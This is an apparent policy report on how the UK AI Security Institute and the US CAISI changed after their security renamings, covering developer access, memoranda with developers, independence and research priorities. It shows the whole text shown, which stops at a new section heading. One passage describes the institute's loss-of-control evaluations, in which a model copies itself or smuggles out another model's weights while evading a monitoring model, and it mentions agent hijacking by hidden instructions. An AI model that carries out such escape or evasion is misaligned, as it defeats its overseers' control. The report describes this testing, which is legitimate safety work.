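# The UK and US AI institutes after their security renamings: what developers share and how independent the institutes look

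## The two institutes before 2025 and what they needed from developers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes", the UK's in November 2023 and the US's in February 2024. The UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. The US dropped "Safety" from its institute's name in June 2025 and changed the name again in autumn 2026. In both countries the new names came with a stronger emphasis on national security.

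Neither institute began with the power to make a company hand over a model, and what they learn depends largely on what developers of frontier models agree to share. The renamings raise the questions of whether the national-security framing changed what developers share and whether it changed how independent the institutes look to outsiders. Answering either requires knowing how things stood before 2025.

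### Founding, money and legal position

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that started in 2023 with £100 million. Ministers made the taskforce permanent that November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and kept it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). They promised in the founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to maintain its 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Three months after the launch, the institute had two dozen researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Now called the AI Security Institute, it reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

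The institute's founding paper placed both "AI safety and security" in scope, but the early agenda was wider than weapons and hacking. In one test of social bias, the institute's researchers asked a language model for career advice on behalf of invented teenagers. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time to a teenager with affluent parents, and 13% of the time to one with the same interests and less affluent parents.

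Ministers also limited the institute's role. It was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Its work would depend on access, but it had little assurance of getting it. Leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access, and ministers could only say that they would seek the same for its successor. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, welcomed government plans to put it on a statutory footing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still has no legal power to compel access and relies on the companies' goodwill.

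The US institute, by contrast, sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years. It followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and had far less money than the UK institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) gives its start-up allocation as $10 million for fiscal year 2024, when NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10 percent. The White House then requested $65 million for the Commerce Department's AI work in fiscal 2025, including setting up the institute, according to IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal*. The institute also had no permanent basis in statute. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues tried to provide one through a spending bill in 2024,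 and Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* still urged Congress to do so in 2025.

Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to give the UK institute pre-release access to their latest models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cites press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to do so by May 2024. By November 2024, Ilott and Leung could name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute on tests of their most advanced models, and they counted 16 models evaluated in its first year. Access therefore went up and down before the renamings, so timing alone cannot tie a later rise or fall to the new names.

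### The rungs of access

Access to a model ranges from a chat window to a copy of the model itself, and researchers usually sort it into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends the model prompts and reads its responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access adds a full view. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

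Those bands are too coarse for comparing what individual companies gave. Seven levels work better, ordered roughly from least to most sensitive, though a company can skip some of them. Two papers explain the uses and risks of different kinds of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews company practice and the research literature. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies, and was supported by Google. It considers only private evaluators, so applying its list of dangers to a government institute requires some caution.

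The lowest level of access is the **public product**, which a tester uses like any other customer. This requires nothing extra from the developer. But refusals and filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may leave too few runs for reliable statistics. Any danger the tester finds is also already present in a product available to customers.

**Early access** solves that last problem because the developer can still change its plans. But the developer accepts some risk of leaks about an unreleased product, spends staff time and may have to delay a launch. How much the tester learns depends heavily on how much time it gets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) estimates one to two weeks for a light automated round, including the report, and several weeks for full red-teaming, in which experts attack the model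 as an adversary would. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Developers keep changing a model until launch, so with a longer window testers may test a version that the public never gets. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of this kind of "bait-and-switch".

When a model doesn't explain how to make a nerve agent, it may lack the capability, or its safeguards may be blocking the answer. Testers can find out which by using a **reduced-safeguard model**, which has some or all refusals and filters removed. The UK institute asked for one in 2024, alongside the version meant for the public. Comparing the two shows how much safety depends on the safeguards, which matters if someone breaks them after release. The institute also wanted to be able to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it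 further on data of the tester's choosing. Supplying a reduced-safeguard model is a direct risk for the developer because the model will help with a cyberattack, and Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use it for one.

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This **written reasoning** helps a tester see whether a model could not do a task or was holding back, and it can reveal dangerous reasoning that the final answer leaves out. Developers worry that a competitor with enough of a model's output can train an imitation on it, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this using ordinary queries. Specialists disagree about how sensitive this access is. Charnock and colleagues class raw reasoning as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues put it one level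 higher.

Details of safeguards include what the filters detect, the score at which they block a request and how often they make errors. These details let a tester target likely gaps and check the company's claims about its monitoring. They would also help an attacker get round the filters.

**Internal documents** cover the make-up of the training data, the company's own test results and its red-teaming records. They help a tester find blind spots and catch misleading claims, such as when a company reports only the scores it obtained with safeguards on. Disclosure can be minimal. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit evaluator, only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Fuller disclosure puts trade secrets at risk, and some test records contain hazardous material, such as information about specific pathogens. Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally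 pass know-how from one to another.

The **weights**, the learned numbers that make up the model, are at the top. Full white-box access lets testers read and alter the model's internal states, and such methods have uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting missed. But anyone with a copy of the weights has the model, and copies can leak. Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the complete model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Developers can offer much of the benefit without handing over the weights by letting testers work on company premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Even partial access can reveal details of a model's architecture, which researchers can work out from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

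Charnock and colleagues think ordinary precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and audit trails, can probably contain most of these risks. Hurel and colleagues concede that some of the threats are still hypothetical. That may not reassure a developer much, since even one leak of weights is irreversible.

### The August 2024 agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* gives the purpose as joint research on evaluating capabilities and safety risks, and on reducing those risks. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It planned to work closely with the UK institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes ran joint tests later that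 year.

A NIST spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities" as the reason for keeping the memoranda secret, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. NIST's announcement did not specify a number of days for testing, mention reduced-safeguard models or internal documents, or set a rule for which results the institute would publish. Outsiders therefore cannot compare these agreements with later ones clause by clause, and have to rely on public statements and system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its tests and risks.

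Public statements were about safety, but they already appealed to the national interest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the deal, saying that testing should happen "at a national level" and that the US needed to keep its lead.

### Developer trust and independence

Developer trust is a company's confidence that an institute will protect what it receives, use it only for the agreed purpose and judge the company fairly. To protect information, the UK institute divided its staff into need-to-know groups in 2024 and gave a code name to each main AI company and each pre-deployment test. The clearest public example of a limit on use comes from ARIA, a separate NIST testing programme. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* rules out using the tests for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes", which gives participating companies written assurance that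 they are not being inspected. The UK institute also settled its methods, scoring rules and report outline before it began work on a model. It did so mainly to cope with short deadlines, but the practice also supports fairness by making it harder to choose a standard after seeing the scores.

The institute and the companies were wary of each other. The institute wanted guarantees that the companies would not log its tests, and it kept its methods confidential so that nobody could game them.

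Independence is the freedom to choose tests and publish results without direction from developers, ministers or security agencies. Each of these needs a separate judgement, because an institute can be independent of one but not another. The UK AI Safety Institute called itself "an independent evaluator" in February 2024, but in the same passage it said that it would publish only a selection of its results and would restrict proprietary information from developers. It is also close to ministers, because it is part of a government department and its current director used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The founding paper said that the institute would draw on the expertise of the defence and national security community, whose knowledge is often secret, which limits what testers can publish. These ties show where influence could enter, but they are not evidence that anybody has used it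 to change a result.

Developers' trust can make an institute look less independent. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute was "very well respected by developers" and that this was why it had early access, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. A company would take this as praise for the testers' competence and discretion, but a sceptical member of the public might wonder what the institute has to avoid saying to keep that respect. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar complaint two years earlier, reporting that many evaluators thought current testing practice served companies better than the public or regulators. It called for legislation with powers to demand models and training data and to block dangerous releases.

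The case for the voluntary model is that developers need to share information with someone. Competition law and trade secrecy limit what rival companies can tell each other, and DSIT hoped in 2023 that the institute could act as a trusted intermediary. Without legal powers, an institute that companies distrust gets little beyond the public product, and its independence is less useful because it has less to report. Both positions have merit, and they do not always conflict, since a tester with deep access can check a company's claims properly, which gives the public more reason to believe the result. Closeness to security agencies might reassure a developer that its weights are safe from thieves, but also make it less sure what else the government will do with them.

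### Evidence for and against a change

The best evidence that a renaming affected what developers share would be a company giving an institute more or less access to comparable models after the renaming than before, with someone at the company or the institute citing the new remit as the reason. If access continued on its earlier trend, that would count against an effect. So would similar changes in access for private evaluators such as METR, which went through no such renaming. Any change could also have other causes. More capable models give developers their own reasons to want outside testing, the EU code raises expectations for everyone, and a government can press companies to share more or less whatever its institute is called.

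Observers' opinions are direct evidence of how independent the institutes look. They suggest a change if critics, developers or foreign governments cite the security remit as a reason to trust an institute's findings less or more, but not if they merely repeat the complaints of May 2024. Judging actual independence requires evidence of conduct. An institute that dropped a test or withheld a report at someone's request would look less independent on that evidence, while one that published a finding embarrassing to a company it relies on for access would look more so. Official announcements are weaker evidence about both independence and what developers share. They show what purpose a government wanted an institute to serve, but a developer may keep sharing exactly what it shared before.

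## February 2025: the UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech to the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. His department published a press release the same day. On 24 February he made a written statement to Parliament and wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. The four texts share much of their wording, but the press release left out one of the institute's main subjects, which may explain why some early readers misjudged the change.

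The timing made the new name look political. Earlier that week, the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, described the new name as mainly an attempt to please Donald Trump. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, also thought Britain was aligning itself with Washington. Kyle gave a different, official reason in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do.

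### The old remit and the new one

The institute's 2023 founding paper set out four areas for early tests: abilities that help people do harm, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Effects on society included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and damage to democracy. Ministers described the same range in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

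The UK government's February 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, named chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been on the 2023 list of test areas and free speech had not, so of the two, Kyle cut only bias from the institute's planned testing.

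The release did not mention loss of control. But Kyle said in Munich that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. He repeated in both later texts that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Meyer nevertheless concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at AI "running amok". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) made a similar inference and compared the new approach to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about who the pilot is.

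The institute's plans proved them wrong. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which has separate programmes on autonomous systems, on controlling them and on making them honest. The table compares that agenda with the founding paper and Kyle's announcement.

| Subject | Plan of November 2023 | Announcement of February 2025 | Agenda of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
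| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, without details |
| Cyber-attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | Cyber-crime only | Yes, with a new team | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes | In the speech, not in the press release | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | No mention | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Ruled out | No |
| Freedom of speech | No mention | Ruled out | No |
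| Wider effects on society | Yes | No mention | Yes, as "societal resilience" |

The renaming changed the meaning of "security" more than it changed the institute's list of subjects. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, and AI safety as preventing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. Almost everything Kyle listed in Munich was safety work under those definitions, but he was using "security" to mean national security and protection from crime.

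The institute also edited its website, according to a Politico report that Transformer quoted. It replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removed references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to individual welfare. It had previously given "public accountability" as a reason for testing models, but now wrote of keeping the public "safe and secure". This matters for independence because a body that tests for public accountability has a stronger duty to publish than one that tests to keep people safe. However, this is only a change in wording, and the institute had been withholding some results since early 2024.

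Transformer reported that Kyle had told The Times the weekend before that he would make the voluntary testing agreements compulsory. In Munich, he assured companies that testing was not a barrier to market access or innovation. No law making the agreements compulsory followed, so developers could still choose what to share.

### The security partners

Kyle named three defence and security partners from within government and set up a new team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

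The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Its role is to help the institute assess "dual-use" scientific abilities, which could serve both ordinary research and weapons-making. Outsiders can learn very little about this work. In its research agenda, the institute lists dual-use science among its six risk areas but says it will not cover the details.

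The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership of government bodies, universities and companies. It started in November 2024 with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024). Plexal, a participating company, listed the AI Safety Institute among the partners at the launch, alongside Dstl and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute was therefore a formal partner of defence and intelligence bodies almost three months before it changed its name.

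The institute identifies ways AI could cause serious cyber harm, with help from LASR and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. It then works out which abilities a model would need in each case and builds tests for them. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated cyber tests. The institute says it has also worked with the NCSC on adapting the rules for reporting software flaws to cover flaws in AI safeguards.

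The criminal misuse team was new. In one early test, the institute and other government bodies wrote requests for help with crimes, such as hiding embezzlement from a company's internal controls. The researchers reworded and repeated the requests to build a large set, put them to various models and used a language model to sort the answers into refusals, insubstantial help and substantial help. The test measured only whether a model would comply with a single written request. The institute planned studies with human participants to find out how much AI adds to what a criminal could find on the internet. The team was still small in mid-2025, when the institute advertised for someone to lead it in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*

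The institute's work with the Home Office has gone furthest on child sexual abuse images. Making or possessing these images is a crime even for testers, so developers could not directly check whether their models would produce them. The institute helped to shape legislation, introduced in November 2025, that would let authorised organisations run such checks, and agreed to consult experts on the conditions alongside the Home Office. The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* also describes precautions for developers and hosting companies, which the institute wrote with Thorn, a child safety organisation.

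A developer would want to know how much of its own material reaches the institute's national security partners. The institute's agenda lists these partners and the US government among the main recipients of its findings. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes exercises and briefings that the institute ran with national security partners. Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, had previously been a senior AI officer at GCHQ. The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

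Results are less sensitive than an unreleased model or a company's internal documents. Neither Kyle's four texts nor the research agenda contains a rule on whether Dstl, the NCSC or the Home Office may use a model that a company has lent to the institute, or read the accompanying documents. The agenda includes a plan to study criminals' prompts "in partnership with AI developers and law enforcement". This work with the police could involve companies' user records, although the institute's description of its existing methods mentions only anonymised, open-source data. What the institute could pass on is also limited, because developers do not tell its researchers how they train and create their top models, according to a May 2026 report in The Star.

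The institute's plans to share with other governments also predated the renaming. Its founding paper promised to share test outcomes with other countries where this was safe, and in April 2024 the UK and US institutes agreed to share access to models. A developer that supplied a model in 2024 therefore had reason to expect that the institute would share its findings with other governments. Kyle later said in Munich that the institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, and that allies would see results the public could not.

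### The Anthropic memorandum

The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed it the day before. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI. The two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and might later work together on science, start-ups and the AI supply chain. The government would also draw on Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude across the economy.

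Under the memorandum's one clause on the institute, Anthropic and the department would continue their existing research through the institute into the abilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it does not specify which models the institute would receive, how early, or with which safeguards removed. It shows that Anthropic was content to keep working with the renamed institute, as Amodei confirmed in the press release, but not whether the new name changed how much the company shared.

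The objection to the deal is that it made the same department both Anthropic's partner and its tester. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted to use Claude to improve public services, and it also houses the institute that looks for dangers in Claude. A damaging finding could embarrass ministers who had just praised the company. Their stake grew when the department chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK. Anthropic says the project, which starts with helping people find work and training, builds on the memorandum. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had also been an early investor in Anthropic, though The Star reports that he took steps to avoid a conflict of interest.

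The government's documents partly address this concern. A separate team, the Sovereign AI unit, made the agreement, and the memorandum leaves future purchasing decisions open. The institute does not approve releases, so it cannot favour a partner in that way. Ministers also said they would seek similar deals with other companies, which reduces the risk of favouring one. By March 2026 the government also had memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Procurement* (2026).

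Those points address concerns about favouritism between companies better than concerns about the department's general interest in its suppliers' success. Kyle signed the memorandum as the minister responsible for both the public services project and the institute. But the memorandum does not give Anthropic control over tests or publication, and the institute has since published unflattering findings about an Anthropic model. The overlap in Kyle's responsibilities is a reason to watch how the institute behaves, but it does not show that anyone has softened a test.

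### Did the work change?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". He also told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ten months later, Beaumont described a shift to a "clearer, more focused remit". The institute's publications and grants allow a rough check of whether its work changed.

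Bias is the clearest exception to Kyle's claim, since the institute had tested for it. But the AI Safety Institute was already moving away from the subject in February 2024. In the post where it reported that a language model had given biased career advice, it also announced a particular focus on psychological effects and on how AI affects what people know and believe. Its next round of published tests, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, AI agents and safeguards. The institute's website lists 25 posts from the year before the renaming, and none has bias in its title. The institute still showed some interest in bias through its funding, and Meyer points out that it had invited grant applications on subjects such as AI reinforcing social biases in transport or emergency services. The announcement therefore ruled out work that had already become marginal in the institute's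 own testing.

After the renaming, the institute expanded its research on persuasion and its other public work on how AI affects society. It published a study of chatbots and voters in September 2025 and, that December, a study in *Science* of what makes conversational AI persuasive, with more than 76,000 participants. In 2026 it added work on models that flatter their users and on whether AI systems say they are AI when people ask. It also ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises workers' productivity, a subject far removed from weapons or crime. The agenda describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, covering topics such as overreliance on AI and disruption to the labour market.

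Loss of control also received more attention. A month after Munich, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed developers losing control of highly intelligent systems among the risks the institute would work on. By May the institute had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model must smuggle out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a monitoring model noticing. The institute's control researchers study how to keep an AI system from causing harm even if it tries to. They built test environments that closely copy the code and infrastructure of leading developers.

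The institute's alignment researchers work on building systems that do not try to cause harm. The institute started a grant scheme for this work, the Alignment Project, with £15 million, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects and put total funding at £27 million. Some of the money comes from outside the British government, from funders including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and Amazon Web Services.

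Posts on the institute's website show a similar pattern. It published 72 between the renaming and the end of October 2026. At least four were about human influence, the institute's heading for persuasion and related work, compared with one of the 25 earlier posts. Another four were labelled "Control", a label none of the earlier posts had. The count is crude because some posts have no label and a short update counts as much as a long study. It also leaves out secret work. The institute acknowledges in its agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, so the count might not reflect even a large move of staff into classified work.

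The account of Geoffrey Irving, the institute's departing chief scientist, also points to continuity. He started by spending about 80% of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest across most of the institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that friction with government had in many ways fallen over time, and that some of the institute's work is good because the institute is an independent research organisation. He had reasons to be positive, since he is staying on as an adviser and was recruiting for his old job, but his account is still evidence against the idea that the security remit pushed long-term safety research aside.

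### First reactions

Supporters of the change thought the new name better described the work the institute was already doing. Hogarth said in the press release that the institute had focused on security from the start. Transformer argued that the government was concentrating on catastrophic risks, and that combining these with questions of bias had made progress harder, because politicians who disliked one part of a package would reject all of it. On this view, calling the work "security" protected it from a partisan fight. In the US, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared less about the label. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes him as saying that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on".

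The research described above mostly supports them, except on bias, which was the subject of the first British criticism. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told reporters that he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether anyone else in government would take the subject on, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the move a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI development. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, complained instead that the institute was too concerned with risk and should have become a centre for putting AI to use.

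In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) answered Birtwistle's question by saying that his department was addressing bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination. He did not say that either involved testing frontier models before release. Under his plan, the government would still work on bias, but not in the one UK body to which developers had agreed to give early access to their models.

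These complaints were about which harms the institute would study. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, raised the question of independence more directly. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, just as the big developers were offering their models for national security work. She argued that such models are themselves a risk, because they have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear the systems for use before they were ready. She wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

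The institute does not certify any system as safe, and Kyle described Dstl's role as assessing risks, not approving military purchases. The research agenda also covers some of the weaknesses that concerned Khlaaf, including hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent and tampering with training data. But a ministry that wanted to use a model could cite a reassuring test despite the institute's disclaimers. Outsiders also cannot judge how thorough the work with Dstl is while its details stay secret. Khlaaf's demand for insulation from industry is harder to meet, because the institute depends on developers for access, as it did under its old name.

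## June 2025 to October 2026: the US institute is renamed twice and drawn towards the White House

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kyle had dropped "Safety" from the British name less than four months earlier. Like Kyle, Lutnick left his institute where it was, which for CAISI was inside NIST. But he also asked CAISI to help American companies compete, which Kyle had not asked of the UK institute. Over the next seventeen months, the US institute was renamed again, lost two directors and stopped publishing its research, while White House officials reportedly began to help run it.

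### What NIST told its research partners

The institute's agenda had started to change before Lutnick's announcement. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, within weeks of President Trump's return to office. In March, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the agreement for members of the institute's research consortium, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that help develop testing methods. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted members to bring. It had also cut a passage encouraging them to find and fix models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. It now asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias" and to making the country more competitive.

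Both governments moved away from testing for discrimination. Kyle said publicly that the UK institute would not focus on bias, while NIST kept using the word "bias" but now meant political slant rather than unfair treatment of groups of people. The consortium agreement is early evidence that the new administration wanted different research. It shows little about what developers shared, since OpenAI and Anthropic supplied unreleased models under separate memoranda.

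### Lutnick's six tasks

CAISI kept much of the institute's earlier role with developers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. President Biden had already given the institute that role in a national security memorandum of October 2024. A single contact is convenient for developers because they can negotiate one agreement and show an unreleased model to one body instead of several departments.

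The department then listed six tasks. One was NIST's traditional work of writing guidelines, here for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helping industry develop voluntary standards. Another was to make voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and to lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security. In its own tests, CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Classified tests came a year later, with a role for the NSA, under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

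The word "demonstrable" could narrow the testing a good deal. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by having it look for some, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model would escape human control. The department did not include loss of control among its examples, though the words "such as" leave room for other subjects, and it never ruled out loss of control the way Kyle ruled out bias. Limiting tests to what testers can measure makes sense for a measurement agency with a small budget, but an institute that waits for a demonstration may start work on a new danger late.

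Two of the tasks concern foreign AI. CAISI would assess the abilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It would also look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to get in) and other "covert, malicious behavior". The department asked for this search for covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, although earlier in the statement it said it would identify threats in systems developed "in the U.S. and abroad".

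CAISI was also to work on test methods and tests with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and the intelligence agencies. As in Britain, the security partnerships were older than the new name. The US institute had led a taskforce on national security testing with several of the same departments since November 2024.

The remaining task had no British counterpart. CAISI would represent American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. It would also help NIST's Information Technology Laboratory ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

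### Promoting an industry and testing it

If CAISI found a serious flaw in an American model and published it, a European regulator could cite the finding as a reason for stricter rules. CAISI would then have to argue against rules that its own evidence supported. A finding against a Chinese model would not create this conflict and might help American companies win customers. CAISI therefore has a motive to be harder on foreign models than on American ones, even if its staff never act on it.

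NIST could fairly reply that its mission has long been to promote American innovation and competitiveness through measurement and standards, and that it still has a good reputation for accuracy. Manufacturers want their instruments to be right, so honest measurement usually serves industry. But the two aims can conflict when NIST tests a company's main product for dangers, because the company may lose money from an accurate result.

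Lutnick's explanation for the change was confusing. He complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards". The institute had no power to regulate or censor anyone, and its agreements were voluntary, so his complaint does not fit its record. Companies could still take his statement as an assurance, much like the one Kyle gave in Munich, that the tests would not hold them back.

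NIST's leaders emphasised continuity. A week after the announcement, the agency's acting director presented the change to its outside advisory committee on a single slide (Burkhardt 2025, *NIST Announcements*). He told the committee that CAISI would be industry's main contact and would stay within NIST. He did not mention foreign regulation or adversaries' systems, though the slide had limited space.

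### How the two renamings compare

| | UK institute, February 2025 | US institute, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's reason | A name that matches what people expect | An end to "censorship and regulations" |
| Dangers named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse; loss of control in the speech only | Cyber, biological and chemical |
| Bias | Ruled out | No mention |
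| Security partners named | Defence scientists, cyber security researchers, the Home Office | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies |
| Foreign models | Tests of models from any country | Tests of adversaries' systems for flaws and foreign influence |
| Help for domestic companies | Left to a separate unit | Resisting foreign regulation, winning control of standards |
| Power to compel access | None | None |

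The British government also wanted growth from AI, but it left commercial partnerships to the Sovereign AI unit, whereas Lutnick included a commercial aim in his instructions to CAISI, which does the testing. This is the most important difference for independence, although the UK institute might still come under pressure from colleagues with commercial aims. CAISI's commercial aim gave American developers no obvious reason to share less with it and, if anything, gave them an ally against foreign regulators.

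Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The trade publication MeriTalk noted that "safety" had gone from the name but took Lutnick to mean that he would not abandon safety concerns. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation was relaxed about the change, as he had been about the British renaming. MacKenzie quotes him in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to CAISI's work on model evaluation, security flaws and the risks of domestic and foreign models, but he worried about whether lawmakers would give it enough resources and authority.

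Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School thought the priorities had changed along with the name. "Language is never neutral," wrote Carvao (2025), who saw a pivot from a vision of AI governance that emphasised long-term risks and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

Carson was more accurate about testing. The tasks involving American developers had hardly changed, and companies kept signing agreements, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. He was also right to worry about funding. In November 2026 the institute's allocation was $10 million a year, the same as its start-up allocation for fiscal year 2024 and about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget.

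When Carvao made his argument in July 2025, it rested on little more than the wording. The part about public accountability looks stronger now, because by August 2026 the institute had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. But the halt came more than a year after the renaming, so it may have had other causes.

### Two directors in four months

The head of CAISI formally answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary. CAISI's top position repeatedly became vacant in 2026.

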